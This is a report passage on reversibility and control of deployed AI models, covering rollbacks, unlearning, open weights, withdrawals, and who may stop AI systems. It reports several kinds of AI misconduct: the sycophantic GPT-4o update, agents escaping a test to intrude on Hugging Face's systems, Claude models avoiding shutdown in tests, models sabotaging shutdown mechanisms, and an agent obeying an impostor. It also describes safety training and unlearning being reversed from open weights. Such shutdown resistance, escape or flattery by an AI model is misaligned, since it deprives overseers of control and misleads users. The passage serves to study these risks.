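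OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) adds that many users reported it endorsing delusions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the free service was back to normal on Tuesday 29 April and that paying users were due to follow that day.

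The episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI's response time, counted from when it discovered the problem, was about two days. The control cost was low because the old version still existed and ran on computers that OpenAI could reach. Hardly anyone had come to rely on the new version after only a few days, whereas people did rely on GPT-4o by the time OpenAI retired it altogether.

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Before release, the update did well on automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was poorly suited to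 finding this fault, since people often like being flattered.

Some expert testers said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. Dating the discovery to Sunday therefore makes the response look faster than it was. Tran's point about the nurse who notices a fault months before the board hears of it applies here too. OpenAI has since said that it will test for flattery and let behavioural problems block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

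The rollback could not undo whatever people had done on the model's advice during those days.

### How completely a model can forget

Machine unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge from a model without the expense of full retraining. A developer might use it to remove private information, copyrighted text or instructions for making weapons. It adjusts the model's existing weights. Because a model does not store each fact in a separate place, the adjustment can miss some of the targeted knowledge or damage other knowledge.

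Diamant and colleagues measured both problems. They applied five unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. They tested the model with four-option multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. They also tried several ways of extracting the knowledge despite the model's training, and recorded the most successful. They also tested the model on safe biology close to the hazardous topics and on general knowledge.

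| Percentage correct | Hazardous biology, asked directly | Hazardous biology, after attempts to extract it | Safe biology on nearby topics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 69 | | 100 | 60 |
| RMU | 25 | 28 | 26 | 40 |
| ELM | 33 | 49 | 48 | 54 |
| NPO | 29 | 54 | 36 | 49 |
| SimNPO | 26 | 60 | 29 | 37 |
| OrthoGrad | 27 | 62 | 38 | 54 |

The model treated with OrthoGrad still had most of the hazardous knowledge, and when the researchers tried to extract it, the model's score rose to 62 per cent. A developer who asked only direct questions would think all five methods had worked. RMU removed nearly all the hazardous biology knowledge, but it also removed most of the safe biology and lowered the general score by a third.

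RMU lowered the general score of a second small model, Zephyr-7B, only from 59 to 58 per cent, but it lowered the score on nearby safe biology from 98 to 47. A developer who relied on the general test would conclude that the correction had done almost no harm, even though a biology student would find the model far less useful.

An AI model wrote the hundred safe biology questions and no human biologist checked them, so the exact size of the damage is uncertain. Larger models may also behave differently. But *ShadowBench* (2026) found a similar trade-off by testing indirect associations as well as direct recall. After unlearning, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the indirect tests fell from 100 per cent to between 58 and 69 per cent. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell further, to between 35 and 40 per cent, but its score on a basic check of its remaining abilities roughly halved. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs*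 (2026) concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods compromise on practicality, completeness or robustness.

Unlearning is therefore more useful for a hosted model, where the developer can keep filters and monitoring in place in case some knowledge survives.

### Models inside other firms' products

Many firms build products on a model that another company hosts. The model's developer still holds the weights, so it can use all the same methods, but it did not design the products and may not know how a change will affect them. An update that improves the model for most people could break a program that relies on answers in a particular format.

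A developer can usually identify its paying customers, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that it may find those customers' users harder to identify. It may therefore have to choose between tolerating one harmful user and cutting off an entire product. The researchers suggest keeping a list of trusted customers, such as emergency services, who can keep access when everyone else loses it. They also advise developers to agree on fallback systems in advance and, where contracts guarantee a minimum level of service, to include exceptions. Without such exceptions, a developer might face pressure to restore a dangerous model.

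Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it, and they worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that are more deeply embedded.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, that nobody should deploy a model in a way that creates dependencies preventing a safe rollback or emergency shutdown. If such dependencies arise anyway, the operators must restore the ability to shut the model down before it does any more safety-relevant work. Tran's hypothetical hospital, which cannot work safely without its AI system, would break this rule.

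Companies' plans are less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one company's policy that mentions returning to an earlier version and, as a last resort, removing a model from the market or deleting it. It criticizes the policy for not specifying what would trigger removal. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls current responses to AI incidents fragmented and sometimes improvised, and recommends separate, tested plans for providers, the firms that use their models, and regulators.

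Even when a developer withdraws an AI system quickly, its effects remain in the organisations that used it. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, lists altered routines, lost skills, damaged trust, unsettled responsibility, and records that still contain the system's judgements. If a model has wrongly marked a customer as a fraud risk, switching it off does not correct the customer's file, and a later system may learn from that file.

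Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. By 2021, two years after the authority stopped using the program, the government had compensated fewer than half of the recognised victims. The case is good evidence that the harm a system causes can continue after the system is withdrawn. There is weaker evidence that organisations keep the habits they formed while using a system. Frimpong acknowledges that nobody has documented how Amazon's abandoned recruiting program affected its later hiring, so any claim about that is an inference.

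### Models on users' devices

Developers can also compress models to run on a phone or laptop. A developer that controls the surrounding software can send a corrected model as an ordinary update, but the device has to be online and its owner may have to agree. If a faulty model is on 50 million phones and 90 per cent of them install the correction within a month, five million will still have the fault. Some of those phones will never receive another update.

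Faults may also take longer to find, because the developer does not automatically see what people ask a model that runs on their own devices. Owners value this privacy, but it also leads Ansari to treat local use as a gap in controls that depend on a provider.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) discusses two ways a developer can keep some control over a released model. The first is to put part of the model on the user's device and keep the rest on the developer's server, so the model stops working if the server does. This makes the model slower, because the two parts have to exchange data repeatedly, and nobody knows how hard it would be for an attacker to reconstruct the missing part of a large model. The second is to tie the model to particular secure hardware. Casper and colleagues expect this to be useful for safety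 only in niche applications, because the hardware is specialised and may be too expensive for smaller developers.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

In August 2025, four months after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI published the weights of a model called gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million downloads of the model a month from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. If OpenAI found a serious fault in gpt-oss-120b, it could publish a better version but could not make anyone switch to it.

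People who have downloaded a model's weights can keep them on their own computers or upload them elsewhere. Hosting sites can remove a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but a determined person can find another copy. The provider of a hosted model can repair it for everyone, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has no guaranteed way to deliver a repair.

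People also alter the weights and share the results. A fault in the original can pass into versions with different names, made by people in several countries who may not know about one another. Researchers can sometimes work out from the weights alone which model a version came from. This helps them trace a fault but does not let them repair other people's copies.

Safeguards outside the model, such as filters, work only if the person running it chooses to use them. Safeguards built into the model can also be undone. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers cheaply reversed safety training once they had the weights. Casper and colleagues report that independent testers have also reversed unlearning, even when it was designed to resist tampering.

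Developers can get more lasting protection by filtering dangerous material out of the data before training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that this can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added later. But the developer has to decide what is dangerous before training the model. Filtering also doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues cite one ineffective attempt with gpt-oss, and an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant document.

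They therefore recommend releasing a model in stages, starting with a small group and publishing the weights only after watching how people use it. In Gans's terms, this lets a developer learn by doing while adoption is still reversible. Adoption of a hosted model can also become irreversible if someone steals its weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

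### The case for open weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that before publishing a model's weights, developers should assess the risks, including what others could do with the model after altering it. It does not conclude that developers should stop publishing weights, and it accepts that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous.

Open weights have considerable benefits. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so few people could study or adapt one if every developer kept its weights private. With open weights, a small organisation can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and can keep sensitive data on its own computers. Independent researchers can also look for faults. Casper and colleagues mention safety research that became possible when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1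 model. In Collingridge's terms, open weights may help people discover a mistake sooner but make it harder to correct everywhere.

Open weights also make users less dependent on the provider. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from everyone in June 2026, its customers had no copy of their own to run. A hospital with an open-weight model can keep the exact version it has tested, even if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its mind. It can also repair a fault without waiting for the developer.

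This protection works equally well for a fraudster. Each user can correct only their own copy, so nobody can correct them all. That may be enough when a fault mainly hurts the user, who then has a reason to fix it, but not when it harms other people, as exhaust fumes did.

One way to settle the question is to ask how much risk a release would add to the risk from existing models and other technologies. In 2024 the NTIA, a US government agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor the risks and act on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each seems acceptable on its own.

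The report also estimates that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, withdrawing a dangerous hosted model may keep its abilities out of general circulation for only about a year. The delay could still help if people use it to prepare. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends research on more reliable unlearning and on tracing harmful models already in circulation.

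### Agents with credentials and memories

Whether an agent's model is hosted or open-weight, its developer may also have to deal with what the agent has set up elsewhere. An agent may hold passwords or access keys for email, bank or cloud accounts, and it may keep notes from one task to the next.

The developer of a hosted agent can limit its tools, require approval for certain actions or stop its model altogether. But a program that the agent has started on a rented server may keep running, and its credentials remain valid until they expire or someone with authority over the accounts cancels them. Perez observes that control over such systems is divided among many parties, so stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running at another. He used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and analyzed 1,213 of them. Where nobody made a feasible stop, people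 mostly lacked the technical means in incidents involving agents, and legal or institutional authority in those involving informational harms.

Agents can also act faster than people can respond. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* would require overseers to detect and interrupt any safety-relevant action faster than the system can carry it out. An agent that acts every two seconds will take 300 actions in the ten minutes its overseers spend deciding what to do. Automatic limits can respond faster, though they will sometimes interrupt harmless work.

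The developer may not know that its agent caused an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and Perez reports that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. These agents were still being tested, so OpenAI should have been able to watch them more closely than agents working for thousands of customers.

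*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* proposes that, after a harmful incident, operators review everything the agent did while its safeguards were inadequate and repair the damage before restarting it. They can cancel an order or restore a deleted file from a backup, but they cannot make someone forget a confidential message.

An AI agent's memory needs correcting separately from its model. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's stored memories of users sometimes made the flattery in the GPT-4o update worse. If a faulty agent has recorded that a supplier is trustworthy and its operators restore an earlier version of the model, that version will read the same note and may act on it. The operators can also restore the memory to an earlier date, but the agent then loses the accurate notes it has made since.

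## What users lose when an AI model is withdrawn

A provider can switch off a hosted model within hours, but its users may have built working methods, habits or attachments around it. Their reliance is the degree to which they would suffer if the model were gone. Reliance is hard to measure while a model is running, because people seldom find out how well they would manage without it. A few withdrawals since 2023 provide some evidence.

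| Withdrawal | Notice | Length | What users could turn to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, April 2023 | One day | Four weeks | Other coding tools, or ChatGPT through a disguised connection |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Little or none | A few days | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Two weeks | Permanent in ChatGPT | Newer OpenAI models |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hours | 19 days | Anthropic's other models and those of rivals |

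### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On Friday 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it took effect the next day. The authority lifted it four weeks later, after OpenAI had responded to the concerns. Everyone in Italy lost the service at once while people in nearby countries kept it, so economists could compare the two groups:

effect of the block = change in Italy − change in the other countries

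In an early study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Their preferred measure was whether a programmer released a version of a program on a given day. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. But three broader measures of activity showed no clear change, and neither did programmers who listed no organisation.

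The two economists have since replaced that paper, so the 50 per cent figure no longer represents their view. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain, and compared four working days before the block with four during it. They found no significant change in overall output, but the chance that an Italian user closed a reported problem on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of about 1.4 per cent.

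Less experienced users did better during the block. They were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices code whose faults they could not recognise, but they concede that it may just have been a distraction. They counted anyone who had opened an account in 2017 or later as less experienced, which is a crude measure because a veteran programmer can open a new account.

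Many Italians looked for a way round the block. Google searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user in Italy appear to be elsewhere, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day. Over the week, the number of people using hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, rose by about 9 per cent. These figures don't measure how many programmers succeeded in getting round the block, and many employers forbid such tools on their networks. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout.

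*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the whole four weeks and reached a different conclusion. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block until four weeks after it. During the block, Italians' productivity, measured by new projects and code contributions, fell by 6.4 per cent, and their use of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4 per cent. When ChatGPT came back, they reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6 per cent more.

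Bonabi and colleagues also found that novices gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found that novices did better without it. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short a period to judge, because software work goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. The objection is fair, but over four months programmers in Italy and France also have more time to diverge for unrelated reasons. Both studies cover only public activity on GitHub, so they miss most of the code that companies keep private.

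A loss of 6.4 per cent is about half an hour of an eight-hour day. But this is an average over all the programmers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If only a quarter of them had been using it and the rest were unaffected, the users would have lost about 26 per cent on average. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few users had probably forgotten how they worked before it.

### GPT-4o goes, returns and goes again

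GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days from May 2024. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours. Paying users could then choose GPT-4o again.

In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) records this as one of users' main grievances in the following months. People who wanted GPT-4o for those conversations could lose it partway through them, even while it was still available to select.

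OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that its newer models now had better personalities and more controls over tone, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so if OpenAI calculated the share from a similar total, some 800,000 people were still choosing the model every day. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users, so the 0.1 per cent figure is weak evidence of what free users would have chosen.

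Software developers kept more than ordinary users did. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the retired models remained available through its API, which lets other firms' programs use them. But Wu points out that the version closest to the one in ChatGPT disappeared from the API on 17 February. The newest version left there dated from November 2024, so even users who could write the necessary software could not recover the model as it was in its last year.

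Two studies of the protest describe what people thought they were losing. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the nine days around the first removal. About 13 per cent described depending on GPT-4o for work, such as for methods built around its particular answers. About 27 per cent described attachment to it as a companion, and 6 per cent described both. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

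Lai also asked what turned disappointment into demands for rights. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28 per cent used the language of rights, compared with 15 per cent of other posts. The figure was 52 per cent for posts with words such as "forced", though there were only 31 of these. Users might have objected less to the same change if they could have decided when to make it, but the study cannot show this because it only measures which words appear together.

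Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to March 2026. About 23,000 of them gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a relationship, and 28 per cent argued that nothing else was equivalent. Only 2 per cent of all the posts with interpretable content were mainly about alternatives or how to move to them. Wu concludes that users doubted whether GPT-4o could be replaced at all.

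Lai and Wu both studied posts under #keep4o, where people who had switched happily to GPT-5 had no reason to post. The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts, and those in Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that posted about ten times each. Both studies therefore describe committed protesters and can't estimate how common their feelings were among users. Wu also used an AI model to sort the posts into categories, and reports only preliminary checks of its reliability.

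The protesters missed some of the qualities that OpenAI regarded as a fault. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that they objected partly to the new model's colder personality. But OpenAI had already withdrawn one update to GPT-4o because it flattered people, and it listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among the improvements in GPT-5. Users' distress at losing a model is therefore evidence that they relied on it, but does not show that it was good for them.

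*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions may lead them to campaign against its removal. Users campaigned for GPT-4o without the model needing to resist being switched off, and in August 2025 they succeeded. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) reaches a conclusion much like Collingridge's, that regulators have a limited time to control how such a model behaves, which runs out as more people become attached to it.

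### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cybersecurity teams and infrastructure companies. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it could comply only by withdrawing both models from everyone.

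According to Perez, the government said it was concerned because someone had demonstrated a way to get past the safeguards. Anthropic trained a filter to block this method, regained permission in stages, and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July.

There is little public evidence of what customers lost or which models they used instead. Anthropic promised, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), that access to all its other models would continue, so customers could go back to whatever had worked the week before. DW described the order as a potential setback for Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, but that would affect the provider rather than its customers.

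Fable 5 had been public for three days when it was withdrawn, too short a time for most firms to rebuild their work around it. Its withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that customers could cope with losing a model they had used for a year. Users of Mythos 5 may have suffered more, because they had abilities that were withheld from the public version. A security team halfway through searching its software for weaknesses would have had to stop or continue with a weaker tool, while attackers carried on.

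The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. With such controls, a provider could obey a similar order without cutting off users the order didn't cover, but it would have to collect sensitive information about all its users in case an order came.

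### What Anthropic promises when it retires a model

Most withdrawals are routine retirements, and Anthropic has made some commitments about them. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, quotes Anthropic's promise of 4 November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, or used heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also promised to question each model about its retirement beforehand and record the answers.

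A model's weights are files, and storing them is much cheaper than keeping the model in service, which requires computers ready to run it. Anthropic estimates that the cost and complexity of offering models to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number offered, which is why it retires models.

Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists four drawbacks of retirement. Users lose models they value, researchers lose the chance to study them, and there may be risks to safety and to the welfare of the models themselves. The safety concern relates to the shutdown problem. The Decoder reports that some Claude models behaved in tests in ways that would help them avoid shutdown. It is unsettled whether AI models have any welfare to protect, and Anthropic presents its measures as preliminary.

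Anthropic tested the questioning on Claude Sonnet 3.6. It describes the answers as generally neutral about retirement, with requests for a standard procedure and for more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then standardised the procedure and published a support page for people moving between models.

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through its full retirement process. Anthropic made an exception and kept the model available after retirement, partly because it was popular, but has not promised to do the same for later models.

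Anthropic's promise to keep the weights makes a retirement easier to reverse, but users lose just as much in the meantime. If Anthropic decided that it had retired a model by mistake, it could bring back the same model instead of trying to imitate it, though the decision would still be Anthropic's. The promise lasts only as long as the company, so it would lapse in a bankruptcy, when customers might need it most.

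### Losing one model and losing them all

Suppose an office needs 100 hours a month to process its invoices by hand, 40 with one AI model and 45 with a rival company's model. If the office loses the first model, it needs five more hours a month, plus some time to set up the second. If it loses every AI model, it needs 60 more. Now suppose the staff get out of practice and would take 120 hours by hand. The first model is as easy to replace as before, but losing every model would now add 80 hours a month.

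Users may not need to rely heavily on any one leading model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found that the median lead in capability lasted about seven weeks, so a customer who loses the best model can expect something as good before long. But capability rankings do not measure the work of switching. A firm may have to rewrite its instructions, test the new model on its own tasks and retrain staff. Some people in Wu's study also called GPT-4o irreplaceable for reasons other than its test scores.

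Substitutes may also become unavailable at the same time. Perez notes that while Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026, OpenAI was delaying the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Both companies still sold older models, but customers who wanted the newest model from either had to wait. Having a second supplier protects customers less when a government restricts both companies than when one company fails.

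People have had time to become more dependent on AI tools as a class. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and about 800 million two years later. In a 2023 survey of programmers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, 70 per cent of respondents used AI tools in their work or planned to. By 2025 the figure was 84 per cent, and about half of the professional respondents used the tools every day. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical. But a government block on all such tools now would probably affect programmers more than Italy's block did in 2023, which covered one new product.

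### Skills that fade with use

People can use a tool daily and still manage perfectly well without it, so high adoption does not by itself prove deep reliance. To measure reliance, researchers have to test people after taking the tool away. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues ran a study close to this, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They studied four Polish centres where doctors examine the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors then used it on some days and worked without it on others.

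The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a drop of about 60 patients in every 1,000. The statistical uncertainty is considerable, with a plausible range of 16 to 105 fewer.

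Doctors who get used to a prompt may look less carefully without one. This is the most obvious explanation, but the study was observational and its two groups of patients came from different months, so the later patients may have had fewer growths or the doctors may have been busier. The study included only 19 doctors, all experienced, and was too short to show whether their detection rate would recover. It also tested a system that recognises images, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

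The Italian block of ChatGPT offers some evidence on the other side. Programmers used new languages less during the block, which Bonabi and colleagues interpret as a sign that ChatGPT had been helping them learn. Yet if people stop using a new language when they lose the tool, they may not have learned it well enough to use it alone. GitHub activity records don't show what programmers could write unaided, so they can't distinguish learning from dependence.

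People may also stop checking what AI systems produce. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models how this habit forms. The model has five strategies, which range from working through every answer critically to accepting it by default. After each use, a person may change strategy:

next strategy = *f*(current strategy, latest experience, history, type of user)

The user's latest experience consists of how competent the AI system seems, whether the user noticed an error, and how much effort checking took. People who mainly want to understand something delegate more as their trust grows and less when they find mistakes. Cautious people end up checking whatever matters most. People who mainly want to get through a lot of work end up accepting answers by default. They rarely check, so they notice few errors and have little reason to start checking.

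Hila extends Arthur's account of lock-in from products to social norms. The result can be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person benefits from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. Suppose ten colleagues share a set of records, and each can save three hours a week by not checking what AI adds to them. The errors that one person lets through waste half an hour for each of the ten, including that person. Anyone who stops checking therefore gains two and a half hours, but if all ten stop, the errors waste five hours for each of them, a net loss of two hours per person.

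Hila argues that agreed standards and institutional rules can prevent this outcome. In the example, each person would be two hours better off if an employer required everyone to check than if nobody checked. However, the model does not specify the function *f*, so it cannot predict how many people will settle into each habit or how quickly. Hila considers the three paths plausible but does not test the model on data.

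If the mechanism is real, it makes mistakes harder to discover as well as making AI harder to remove. An organisation whose staff accept a model's answers by default would take longer to notice that the model had gone wrong, and would then have fewer people able to take over its work.

### What organisations keep in reserve

The right fallback depends on what an organisation is afraid of losing. An organisation worried about losing one model can keep a contract with a second provider, or an open-weight model on its own computers. Developers who need consistent behaviour can use a fixed, dated version for as long as the provider offers it. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have tested plans for leaving outside technology suppliers that support critical work.

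None of this helps if AI as a whole becomes unavailable or untrustworthy. An organisation would then need people who can still do the work without it, and those people need regular practice. Aviation has faced this problem for longer. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because continuous use of the autopilot could weaken their skills.

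Occasional practice may not be enough to maintain doctors' skills. In the months after the Polish centres introduced their AI system, doctors performed nearly half of their examinations without it, but their unaided detection rate still fell. If the AI system caused the fall, a hospital that relies on its staff as a fallback has to measure how well they work without the system, both before and after adopting it.

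## Who may order a deployed AI system to stop

A provider that can switch off a faulty model may not want to, and the people who notice the fault may have no power to make it do so. Perez, a law professor, argues that talk of a "kill switch" hides this problem because it treats stopping as a matter of equipment. He divides it into four questions:

1. What can people interrupt, and is it safe to do so?
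2. Who may order the interruption?
3. What evidence is enough to justify it?
4. Whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence?

### From escalators to AI agents

As technology becomes more complicated, so do the answers about who may order it to stop. In this comparison, a deployer is an organisation, such as a bank or a hospital, that uses an AI system.

| | What people can stop | Who may stop it | Evidence needed | Whose knowledge counts |
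|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine, at once | Anyone present | A visible hazard | Anyone's |
| Process plant | The process, in a set order | Trained operators, regulators, courts | Readings past a fixed threshold | Certified experts and officials |
| Railway | One train, in coordination with others | Passengers raise the alarm, drivers and controllers respond | Signals defined in rule books | Passengers and staff |
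| AI agent | Parts of the system, at several places | Developer, deployer and infrastructure firms, each for its own part | Mostly the company's own judgement | Divided among developer, deployer and users |

Even an escalator's stop button can go unused in an emergency. In February 2026 a man fell and got trapped at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons in case pranksters used them, and put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

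Stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause an explosion or a toxic release, so operators have to shut it down in a set order. After a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one.

On a railway, stopping one train affects the trains behind it. If a passenger on a modern train pulls the alarm between stations, the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform. In 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage on the London Underground pulled the alarm. It worked, but nobody told them so, and after seeing little response they climbed out onto the track.

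An AI agent combines these difficulties. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt one: the model, its connections to other software, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies may control these places, so stopping the agent completely may require several companies to act.

An agent may also resist an order to stop. In more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs. Most were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt. The tests were contrived, and resistance was much rarer, at about 16 per cent, in a set of more realistic scenarios.

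Other agents obey too readily. One followed instructions from a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. It shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges. A deployed system therefore needs a reliable way to check who is giving a stop command.

A model's output takes effect only when ordinary software carries it out, so someone with the right authority can cancel a password or close an account regardless of what the model outputs. Perez therefore wants the law to rely on controls that the agent cannot change.

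### What stopped harmful systems in practice

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He used 80 of them to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He then removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

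Nobody stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or about 80 per cent. Of the other 241, the developer or another private organisation withdrew the system in 76, government agencies in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. Automatic cut-offs inside the system stopped it in the remaining 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but only if someone first created the legal or institutional authority to require it or the technology to carry it out.

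| Type of harm or system | Incidents | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 139 | 92% | 8% |
| Societal harm | 143 | 90% | 10% |
| Informational harm | 286 | 83% | 17% |
| Physical harm | 64 | 20% | 80% |
| System that is not an agent | 538 | 87% | 13% |
| System that assists a human decision | 59 | 58% | 42% |
| Agent | 35 | 14% | 86% |

The 80 per cent figure does not mean that four in five harmful systems stayed in use, because Perez did not count withdrawals made after the harm was complete. For example, he recorded no stop when a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall, although the mall took its robots out of service within days. The database also contains only reported incidents, and people are less likely to report a harm that somebody quietly prevented.

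Missing authority accounts for 80 per cent of the 632 cases, but this figure depends heavily on how he classified deepfakes and similar content. He counted these as legal gaps, although he accepts that nobody can reliably screen them out in advance. If every informational harm counted as a technical gap instead, which is an extreme assumption, the legal share would fall to 43 per cent.

One of his main examples of a lack of authority to stop a system is also doubtful. American courts used COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, despite evidence that it was inaccurate and racially skewed. Wisconsin's supreme court heard a challenge to COMPAS and allowed its use in sentencing, with some cautions. The court seems to have had the power to stop the system but chosen not to.

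The result for agents comes from a small and mixed group. Of the 30 agents for which the technology was missing, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software agents, so it is weak evidence about the newest AI products. The two language models gave the same answer on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent of incidents. Perez resolved the disagreements by rules he had set beforehand and decided the hardest cases himself. He also checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the answer in five.

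### What forty sets of rules require

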